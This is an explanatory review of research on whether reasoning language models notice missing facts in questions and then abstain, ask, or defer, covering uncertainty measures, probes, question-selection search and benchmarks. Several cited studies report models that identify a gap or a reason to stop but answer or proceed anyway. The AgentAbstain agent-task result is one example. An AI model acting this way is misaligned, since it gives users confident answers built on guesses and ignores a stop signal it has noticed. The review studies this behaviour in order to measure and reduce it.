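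Models mostly fail to detect a missing goal. In CRITIC-math, when DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus failed to ask about a missing goal, their reasoning identified the need to ask only 1–5% of the time, compared with 19–28% for missing premises. A reminder to ask raised DeepSeek-R1's rate on missing goals from 4.3% to 48.7%, so it can detect this kind of gap but seldom checks for it without a reminder.

A model may also overlook a gap because the question supplies a number to fill it, as in Madiraju's example about the Normans. In a separate test on one small model, Madiraju replaced an intermediate number in a chain of thought with a wrong one, and the model flagged a problem only 34% of the time. A model may therefore treat a guess made early in a long chain as a fact later.

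Other work suggests that reasoning models have more trouble abstaining than noticing that information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models from six families abstained less than their ordinary versions, even though they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

### What carries over to trees and graphs

All these experiments tested models that were trained to reason and that write their reasoning as a single chain. None used Tree of Thoughts or Graph of Thoughts, so they do not show that branching or merging makes a model less likely to abstain. The harm they found may come from training that rewards definite answers or teaches the model to imitate them, and running an ordinary model inside a search program does not change its training.

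In Tree of Thoughts, one branch may mention a missing fact, but the evaluator determines whether the search acts on it. Madiraju tested four models in a similar role by showing them solutions with a necessary step deleted and asking whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78–99% of these solutions. This is often defensible, since a reader can work out the missing step. A deleted calculation also differs from a missing fact. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an evaluator would object to an omission unless explicitly told to look for one.

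### Models released in 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those above. Most published single-turn tests of the 2026 models use related problems, such as a missing answer option or a nonsensical question, rather than a missing fact.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all using high reasoning effort, on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place, and "I abstain from answering" was always available. Removing the correct option increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

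The models' general willingness to answer varied far more. Even when the correct option was present, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2%, so Astra's recall of about 74% on the questions with no correct option mostly reflects a general tendency to abstain. This caution may be sensible, because the questions ask for the results of particular studies and the models had no access to the papers. Wilcox and colleagues did not vary the reasoning effort, so their test cannot show whether more reasoning helps.

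A test published by Arena, a site that compares AI models, did vary the amount of reasoning. It has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense, and three models judge whether each response clearly rejects the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the questions 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Sonnet was also one of the judges, which may have raised its score slightly. Across more than 80 models, using more reasoning tokens did not reliably improve the results, and in several model families turning reasoning on made them worse.

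The large differences between developers suggest that training affects whether a model stops more than the amount of reasoning does. *AgentAbstain (2026)* tested models that carry out tasks with tools. Even the best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, found the reason to stop but went ahead anyway in 17.5% of the runs where it should have stopped. It failed to look for that reason in only 1% of those runs.

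## Does disagreement between reasoning paths reveal a gap?

When a model identifies a missing fact but answers anyway, an external program could still stop the answer, for example by sampling many chains for the same question and comparing their final answers. If the question contains enough information to determine a single answer, sound chains should mostly agree. If each chain has to fill in a missing number with a guess, the guesses may differ, and the program could abstain or send the question to a person when the answers vary widely. Self-consistency already collects such answers to improve accuracy, so the check would add little computation.

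### Vote share and semantic entropy

The simplest measure of spread is the vote share, the proportion of chains that end in the most common answer. Suppose a model generates ten chains for the shortened apples problem, which omits how many apples John has left, and five end in 8, three in 10 and two in 3. The vote share is 5/10, or 50%.

Vote share ignores how the other five answers are distributed. Entropy takes them into account, but it is misleading if a program treats "8", "eight" and "He had 8 apples" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

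SE = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For the ten answers above, this gives

SE = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

The value is 0 bits if all ten answers mean the same thing and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits if all ten differ in meaning. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would also give 3.32 bits, even if they all meant 8.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Their standard version weights answers by the probabilities the model assigns them. The version above, which only counts answers, performed about as well.

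AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score predicts wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, while entropy over wordings averaged 0.69.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between runs. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

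### When every chain makes the same assumption

A model can be systematic about missing facts too. If all ten chains assume that John has no apples left, the answer 3 wins by 10 votes to 0. The table compares this with three other invented cases:

| Problem and chains | Answers | Vote share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened, all assume none left | 3 (ten times) | 100% | 0 |
| Complete, all correct | 8 (ten times) | 100% | 0 |
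| Shortened, chains assume 5, 7 or none left | 8 (five), 10 (three), 3 (two) | 50% | 1.49 |
| Complete, some chains make mistakes | 8 (five), 2 (three), 5 (two) | 50% | 1.49 |

The first two cases have the same score, although only the complete problem supports its answer. The last two also have the same score, although a clarifying question would help with only one of them.

If a chain assumes that r apples are left and calculates correctly, it answers r + 3. Different assumptions give different answers, so the entropy of the answers equals the entropy of the assumptions. If John could equally well have any number of apples from 0 to 7 left, the real uncertainty is 3 bits, but a model that always assumes 0 will always answer 3, and its answers will have zero entropy. A user can therefore infer from agreement that the chains made the same assumption, but not that the prompt supports it.

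Voting can also hide a correct abstention. If six chains end with the answer 8 and four end with the reply that the problem omits the number left, self-consistency returns 8. A program designed to detect gaps would do better to treat those four replies as a warning than to discard them as losing votes.

Branches of a tree are an even less reliable sample. When a single prompt asks for several different candidates, they differ partly because the prompt asked them to, and pruning then removes some of them. For example, if a Game of 24 puzzle left out the fourth number, the search would tend to keep branches whose assumed number makes 24 possible. The surviving branches could agree because the evaluator had discarded the others.

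### Tests with repeated errors and missing details

Models sometimes repeat the same mistake across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. On science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones.

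Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a classifier on the internal activations of both the original model and a second one. But these were mostly questions with a known answer that the model got wrong. Two models might still make the same assumption about a missing fact, particularly if one assumption seems natural.

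*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of incomplete questions. The researchers wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer and made an incomplete copy of each, typically by replacing a specific name with a vague expression. Human annotators checked that nobody could answer the copies without clarification. Five models without reasoning training answered both sets, and the researchers used 16 methods to score the models' uncertainty.

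The researchers ranked the answers by uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain ones first and measured how quickly the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means it was ideal. On incomplete questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | Complete questions | Complete and incomplete |
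|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.358 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.438 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.611 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse when the test included incomplete questions. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer the same reading of a question each time, so their samples agreed. In Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty was lower for answers to incomplete questions than for wrong answers to complete ones. Some of semantic entropy's remaining score of 0.444 comes from separating right and wrong answers to the complete questions, so the score doesn't show that the method found many gaps.

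Answers sometimes disagree more when information is missing. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed increasing amounts of text from passages that accompanied factual questions. The expected rise in entropy was clearest on questions that depended on the passage, although the researchers had selected these partly by entropy. The rise was weaker over the whole set, which included questions that models could answer from memory. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning of missing information, but agreement is poor evidence that the model has everything it needs.

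### When answers differ and nothing is missing

Some questions have several good answers even when they are fully specified. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. On questions with one answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking the models' errors, where 0.5 is chance. On two datasets that included questions with several valid answers, it scored 0.52 to 0.59 on one and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other.

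They also prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can fix this. Let p be the model's distribution over K answers and p* the true distribution. They measure the model's error by

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σₖ p*ₖ log(p*ₖ / pₖ)

If p* equals p, the error is 0. If the only correct answer is the one the model considers least likely, the error is at least log K, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. The same p can therefore come from a model with no error or one with a large error. Tomov and colleagues study only ambiguity that no clarification can resolve, so their results show why spread causes false alarms but don't measure how well spread reveals missing facts.

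Checking whether the answers conflict would remove some false alarms. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note that "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct locations for the Colosseum, whereas "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. In their system, one language model generates up to ten candidate answers and a second judges whether each pair is compatible. The system detected ambiguous questions better than the earlier methods they tested. For the apples, this check would raise a warning because 8 and 10 conflict. If every chain answered 3, it would not help because there would be no conflict to detect.

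Another option is to compare the reasoning as well as the answers. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chains can agree on an answer but give contradictory explanations. One chain might reach 3 by assuming that John has none left, and another by confusing the apples he gave away with those he had originally. Comparing their claims would expose the difference, but ten chains that made the same assumption would still look consistent.

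*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretations of a question instead of answers to it. The method has a model list possible clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. "When did the series The Office end?" might produce one group for the American series and one for the British. This detected ambiguity slightly better than comparing answers, with an average AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Both scores are fairly close to chance, and the method depends on the model generating the alternative interpretations.

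The answers can still help show whether a gap matters. Suppose someone asks whether John originally had more than two apples. Chains that use 0, 5 and 7 as the number left will all give the answer yes, so the missing number makes no difference. Agreement is much better evidence that a gap doesn't matter when a program has deliberately varied the assumed value than when every chain uses the same one.

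### How written reasoning hides uncertainty

A chain of thought can make the probability of a model's final answer misleading, even when repeated samples would give different answers. Once a chain contains "He has 5 left", the answer 8 is almost certain to follow. The uncertainty was in the choice of 5, so a detector that uses only the final answer's probability will miss it.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured a similar effect on factual errors. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% and lowered the entropy of its answer probabilities from 23.96 to 6.63 on the paper's scale. Those probabilities also became a poorer guide to the model's remaining errors, with the AUROC for detecting them falling from 0.860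 to 0.774.

The main experiment tested eight detectors across four models, four datasets and three step-by-step prompts. The detectors used answer probabilities, other internal signals, agreement between samples or the model's own assessment. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), so the prompts often harmed detection, but far from always. This count does not measure how large the losses were.

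In one case, a model gave the wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, its response added that the answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that methods based on agreement held up best. The two detectors that relied on agreement got worse in 48 and 56 of their 96 comparisons each, and one in which the model checked its own answer against samples got worse in 68 of 96. A detector based on attention, an internal signal, got worse in only 41 of 96. None of these tests removed a fact from a question, so they show how reasoning affects detecting errors, and its effect on detecting gaps may differ.

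### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A simpler measure needs only one chain. Reasoning models tend to write more on problems they have difficulty with, and Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used this to defer questions to a human expert. A program counts the tokens in the model's output and defers the question if the count is above a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of output length defers 10% of questions.

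They tested three reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, all with numerical answers. Accuracy here covers only the questions that the model kept:

| Model | Accuracy, nothing deferred | Accuracy after deferring | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 97% | Over 99% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 97% | Up to 20% |
| o3 | 96% | No gain | Up to 20% |

Qwen3 made about 14 errors in total. Deferring some 37 questions removed around ten of them, and Qwen3 had answered the rest of the deferred questions correctly. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that the rule may have failed for o3 because of how OpenAI optimised that model's reasoning.

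A second version of the system saves time by giving each question to Llama 3.1 405B first. That model rates how likely its answer is to be true, and a program then returns the answer, passes the question to the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, or sends it straight to the person. When Llama handled 60% of the questions without DeepSeek-R1, the average response time fell by 37% and the cost by 46%. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

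Every question in the test had an answer, and the researchers assumed the expert would always find it immediately. But no mathematician could supply John's missing number, and a token count does not show whether a question is hard because of the mathematics or because a fact is missing.

Missing numbers make reasoning models write more, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged only about 3,200 tokens on the incomplete school problems that Fan and colleagues used. A later version of the model averaged about 9,800 tokens on the hard MATH questions. A length threshold suited to the MATH questions would probably miss most of the incomplete school problems. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how valuable the expert's time is.

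### Reading the gap from internal states

A program can also look for missing information before the model writes anything. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes like the one Liu, Liu and colleagues used, but on the activations at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems also worked on another, with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.97 across six models.

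To test whether this signal improves results, the researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement of a task at a time. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems, writing short programs and writing sentences based on data. The researchers trained new probes for these conversations because probes trained on single questions failed to identify when the user had said enough. If a probe indicated that information was still missing, a program had the model ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with a requirement that had not yet come up.

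Depending on the model, the probe flagged 68–90% of the turns at which information was missing, and 74–88% of its flags were correct. Random flags were correct 54–58% of the time. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct result:

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
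| Questions at random times | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Questions timed by the probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Questions timed by the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Recap before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

Asking at the right time was much better than asking at random times. But the probe clearly helped only Granite and Gemma compared with no special method, and it made Qwen worse. Restating everything the user had said before giving the final answer worked better than the probe for Qwen and Granite, and about as well or slightly better for the other models.

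Better detection would not have raised success much. With the true labels, which identify every incomplete turn, success was at most eight points higher than with the probe. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to how the models used the replies. In these conversations, the user eventually supplied the remaining requirements without being asked, so a model that answered too early could correct itself. The owner in the prednisone example might never mention her dog's weight unless the model asked. In that case, a well-timed question would be worth more than this test suggests.

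On single questions, a program that replaced the answer with an abstention whenever the probe flagged a gap raised correct behaviour by 15 to 21 points. A one-line instruction to abstain beat the program by 5 to 9 points. The probe's threshold did not transfer well between kinds of question. In two models examined more closely, the probe flagged 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions about text passages, although it usually still ranked incomplete questions above complete ones within each set.

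## Can a search tree choose questions to ask?

A model that has detected that it lacks information still has to choose what to ask. Tree search looks suited to this, because each question is like a move and each reply leads to a new position. Hu and colleagues based their method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, on this idea. It branches like Tree of Thoughts, but its nodes are questions and replies instead of partial solutions, and it scores each question by how far the reply would narrow down the possibilities.

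### How the method scores a question

The method starts with a list of possibilities, such as eight diseases that a patient might have, and treats them all as equally likely. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The language model proposes several yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the remaining possibilities into those that would lead to a yes and those that would lead to a no. The two groups become two branches.
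3. On each branch, the model proposes follow-up questions and sorts the smaller group again. The experiments used three follow-ups at a time and looked three steps ahead.
4. A formula scores every question in the tree by how evenly it divides the possibilities.
5. A program passes the scores up the tree to give each opening question a total.
6. The user gets the opening question with the highest total, and the reply removes some possibilities from the list.

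The score is based on expected information gain, the average amount by which a reply reduces uncertainty. If a share p of the possibilities would lead to a yes, the gain in bits is

IG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight equally likely diseases, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four of them cause a fever, asking about fever leaves four possibilities (2 bits) whatever the patient replies, so the gain is 1 bit. If only one of the eight causes a rash, asking about a rash has a 1/8 chance of identifying the disease and a 7/8 chance of leaving seven possibilities (2.81 bits). The expected remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is only 0.54 bits.

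Hu and colleagues sharpened this score by dividing it by a penalty for uneven splits:

R = IG / (1 + |p − (1 − p)| / λ)

They set λ to 0.4. For eight diseases, the two scores are:

| Split | Information gain | Sharpened score |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3–5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 2–6 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 1–7 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0–8 | 0 | 0 |

The sharpening made little difference in a test with GPT-3.5. It raised the success rate on three datasets, lowered it on one and left one unchanged, and the largest change was 2.8 points.

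Looking ahead can change which question wins. Suppose a question about fever splits the diseases 4–4, and the model thinks of two follow-ups for each reply. After a yes, one follow-up splits the four diseases 2–2 (1 bit) and the other 1–3 (0.81 bits). After a no, both split them 1–3. The method averages the follow-ups on each branch and weights the branches by their probability, which gives

1 + ½ × 0.91 + ½ × 0.81 = 1.86 bits

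A question about coughing splits the diseases into groups of three and five, so it gains slightly less at first than the fever question. But if its follow-ups split the three diseases 1–2 and the five diseases 2–3, its total is about 1.91 bits, which is higher than the fever question's. With the sharpened score, the fever question scores higher, 1.52 to 1.18, because the penalty makes an even first split worth more than good follow-ups.

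When Hu and colleagues used the best follow-up instead of averaging the follow-ups, GPT-4's success rate on one set of guessing games fell from 71.2% to 63.7%. Averaging is still a slightly odd choice, since the model would later pick the best follow-up.

### Guessing games, diagnosis and repairs

The experiments covered three tasks. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify an object from one of two lists, called Common and Things. In medical diagnosis, it had to name a patient's disease within five turns, and in troubleshooting, it had to find one of 153 faults in cars and laptops. GPT-4 played the user and was given the right answer.

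These are the success rates when GPT-4 also asked the questions and had the full list of possibilities. DX and MedDG are the medical datasets:

| Method | Common | Things | DX | MedDG | Faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 50.5 | 30.5 | 91.3 | 72.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 20.7 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Chain with voting | 55.1 | 18.5 | 48.5 | 26.7 | 42.5 | 38.3 |
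| Tree of Thoughts | 28.8 | 18.5 | 70.3 | 60.3 | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Tree told to halve the possibilities | 42.6 | 25.0 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 71.2 | 37.5 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 |

Hu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 38.1% over direct prompting across five models, all now long out of date. In absolute terms, the success rate rose by about 11 percentage points.

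The table suggests that a tree needs a suitable goal to help much with this task. Telling the model to look for questions that halve the possibilities raised the ordinary tree's average by 16 points. Replacing the model's own ratings in that tree with the sharpened score improved results by a further 5.9% on average. The prompt for Uncertainty of Thoughts also tells the model to make the yes and no groups differ by no more than one, so some of its advantage may come from that instruction.

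The extra computation does not explain the whole advantage. When Hu and colleagues deepened the tree with the halving instruction until it used about as many tokens as their method, it solved 86.7% of the medical cases, while their method solved 92.5%.

DX is a weak test of question-asking, however. It has only five diseases and allows five turns, so a program that named one disease per turn would presumably get every case right. The average number of turns is more informative, and the method reduced it from 3.3 to 2.1.

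### Deciding whether to ask

Uncertainty of Thoughts chooses which question to ask but never decides whether one is necessary. Its prompts tell the model to ask questions from the start, and the turn number determines when it should start guessing. In the medical task, a reminder to name the disease appears from the third turn. In the other two tasks, a similar reminder appears from the fourteenth.

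The method could be extended to make this decision. Its list of possibilities plays the same role as the set of context-supported answers in Gu's definition of an answerable question. If only one possibility is left, the uncertainty is zero and there is nothing to ask. If several are left and no available question separates them, the program could abstain or defer.

Such a rule would depend on the list being right. In the shortened apples problem, a model that assumed John had 5 apples left would list only 8, and the program would find nothing missing. The method would fail at the step meant to detect the gap, before any search began.

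Hu and colleagues also tested a version in which the model writes its own list of five or ten possibilities and revises it after each reply. In 20 Questions, it first asks three questions with a direct prompt, because at the start it has nothing to base a list on. GPT-4's average success rate was 48.7% with this version, compared with 38.7% for a direct prompt that also had no list. The method succeeded much less often than it did with the full list, falling from 97.0% to 49.1% on DX. If the patient's disease is not on the model's list, a question that divides the list evenly may reveal little about the disease.

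The method also treats every reply as conclusive. Hu and colleagues note that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19, so the program should lower the probability of the disease instead of ruling it out. And yes-or-no questions are a slow way to find a number. If eight answers are equally likely, asking John how many apples he has left gains all 3 bits at once, while the best yes-or-no question gains 1 bit.

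### Choosing one missing fact

*QuestBench* tests how well a model chooses which question to ask, using problems most of which are missing exactly one fact. A logic puzzle in its style might have three rules: smart people are jittery, people who are both jittery and worried are pleasant, and pleasant people are worried. Alice is smart. Is she pleasant? The rules already imply that she is jittery, so the answer depends only on whether she is worried. Asking whether she is stubborn would not help.

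A program can find the right question by working backwards from "pleasant" through the rules. The planning problems are similar, but the missing fact is the position of a block, and the model needs it to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack. Some of these problems need no question, and the list of choices includes asking none.

Li and colleagues compared a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows how often each model chose a correct question, as a percentage, before and after adding the request for steps:

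| Model | Logic | Planning | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4 → 31.6 | 24.5 → 16.4 | 86.8 → 92.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 → 36.8 | 7.5 → 34.0 | 91.3 → 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1 → 29.2 | 19.8 → 21.3 | 77.8 → 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 → 34.6 | 47.3 → 46.2 | 84.7 → 86.1 |
| o1-preview, direct prompt only | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 10 levels | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 |

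Written steps helped Claude a lot in planning but made GPT-4o worse. The last row shows an ordinary search program that worked on the formal rules and almost always found the right question. So search can choose questions very well once someone has turned the problem into rules and variables. The models had to do the equivalent work from a text prompt.

Li and colleagues also tested detection. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. The score is F1, which is high only if a model catches most incomplete problems and rarely says "not sure" about complete ones:

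| Model | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.3 → 83.7 | 60.9 → 62.9 | 36.3 → 46.0 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 → 96.6 | 59.9 → 68.5 | 57.1 → 58.9 | 10.8 → 15.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4 → 88.2 | 55.3 → 65.1 | 47.4 → 53.4 | 9.9 → 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22.4 → 12.4 | 36.8 → 28.6 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| Random labels | 42.9 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |

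The first column is some of the best evidence that a chain of thought can reveal missing information. Its problems are school mathematics already written as equations, and asking for steps raised the scores of all three non-reasoning models by at least 31 points. A missing value is easy to see when a model substitutes numbers into equations one at a time. The gains were much smaller when the same kind of problem was written in words. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the only reasoning model in the table, did worse on both forms when asked for steps.

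In planning, the models hardly ever answered "not sure". Although 41.8% of the problems lacked a fact, with a direct prompt GPT-4o gave that answer on 0.7% of all the problems and Claude on 4.6%.

### Looking facts up

A model may need to get a missing fact from a database instead of from the user. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) turned GSM8K problems into a search task. They separated each question from its premises, rewrote every premise as a document such as a receipt or an inventory log, and put all 32,315 documents in one database. The model sees only the question and has to find the numbers with a search tool. To stop the model from simply searching for the main character, they removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents.

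| Model | Correct answers | Found every needed document | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.0% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Grok-4 | 53.0% | 42% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 25% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 8% | 0.9 |

The arithmetic is primary-school level, but GPT-5 scored about 33 points higher when the prompt contained all the documents. DeepSeek-V3 lost up to 80 points without them. It averaged fewer than one search per problem, so it must have answered some problems without searching.

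When Zhu and colleagues prompted three open-weight models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy rose only slightly. The more accurate models tended to return to a topic they had searched earlier, after trying something else. A tool that encouraged returning to earlier topics improved results in most cases.

Zhu and colleagues excluded Claude Opus from the comparison partly because it often asked the user for more information. The test had no user to reply, but with a real user, asking might have been the best response.

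### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the most thorough of these tests. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and 20 Questions. In most of them, the model asks for one fact per turn and decides when to stop and answer.

The difficulty depends on k, the smallest number of facts that will settle the answer whatever their values turn out to be. Suppose an animal must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, so k is 3 if no smaller set of available facts would do. Learning that it has gills can end the search sooner, since only the shark has them.

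To guard against lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues gave each problem several possible hidden answers, so that always choosing the likeliest one would not work. For the same reason, they measured final sufficiency, the share of conversations in which the model obtained enough facts to determine the answer, whether or not it then got the answer right. In the logic and gene problems, the program that answered the model's questions chose truthful replies that left as many possibilities open as it could.

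The gene problems in the table ask whether a particular gene ends up switched on or off. The figures are percentages for final sufficiency:

| Model | Logic, k = 1 | Logic, k = 3 | Genes, k = 1 | Genes, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 38.0 | 94.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 40.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 |
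| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 97.8 | 90.3 | 58.0 | 4.5 |

Every model did worse when more facts were missing, but the best model depended on the subject. GPT-5 was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder logic problems and far behind it on the harder gene problems. In both cases, the better model asked more questions. On the logic problems, GPT-5 averaged 4.7 turns and Gemini averaged 3.2. On the gene problems, GPT-5 averaged 2.9 and Gemini averaged 3.9. However, GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information in 82% of the logic conversations with k = 3.

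Accuracy hides much of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69.8% of the harder logic problems correctly, although it had enough information for only 38.0%. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing on the rest would bring its accuracy to about 69%.

School mathematics in equation form was much easier. GPT-5-mini obtained enough information at least 99.8% of the time, even with four numbers missing, and almost never asked for more than it needed. In medicine, models that obtained every necessary fact were still less accurate if they asked in the wrong order, because an earlier finding can determine which examination is relevant next.

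These results are weaker evidence of whether a model would ask for information without being prompted. Every problem lacked information, and the standard logic prompt included a reminder in capital letters that the facts were insufficient. Removing that reminder lowered final sufficiency. When Huang and colleagues asked how many facts were missing from the logic problems, the models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but the test included no complete problems, so it could not measure how often they would report missing facts when there were none. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of the problems with one missing fact and 25.5% of those with three. At k = 2, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

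The models' written reasoning also shows that noticing missing information is not enough. In the logic problems, a model's general remark that it needed more information had almost no relation to whether it eventually obtained enough. Models were more likely to succeed if the facts they considered asking about were the ones that mattered.

### Does skill at solving predict skill at asking?

A model's skill at solving problems only weakly predicts its skill at choosing questions to ask. In *QuestBench*, the rank correlation between solving the complete version of a problem and choosing the right question for the incomplete one was between 0.22 and 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Li and colleagues then kept only the problems that each model could solve when complete. GPT-4o's score for choosing questions in planning rose from 24.5% to 33.4%, so some of its errors there probably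 came from weak planning. Its score in logic stayed at 27.4%.

The ability to detect that something is missing was an even weaker predictor of the ability to identify what is missing. The correlation was about 0.1 in logic and planning and under 0.3 in mathematics.

MT-InfoSeek shows that models can solve problems well yet be poor at asking for the information they need. When the prompt supplied the missing values, Qwen3-30B solved 97.6% of the logic problems with k = 3, and gpt-oss-20B at medium effort solved 89.8%. When the models had to ask questions instead, Qwen obtained enough information 27.5% of the time and gpt-oss 50.5%.

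A model must also be able to use the reply to a good question. Huang and colleagues measured the expected information gain of each question in games of 20 Questions, much as Hu's method does. Models that asked more informative questions usually identified the object more often, but some models with similar information gain differed considerably in accuracy. When several models read the same finished conversation, the stronger ones named the object correctly more often.

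## Does deferring have to be trained?

A model can detect that a fact is missing, and even identify which question would supply it, but still guess. Whether it guesses depends partly on how its training scored guesses, questions and admissions of ignorance.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

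p − c(1 − p)

Answering therefore beats abstaining only if

p > c/(1 + c)

The last column of the table applies this to the shortened apples problem, assuming that John is equally likely to have any number of apples from 0 to 7 left, so a guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being right.

| Penalty c | Answer only if p is above | Average score of a 1-in-8 guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.75 |
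| 9 | 90% | −7.75 |

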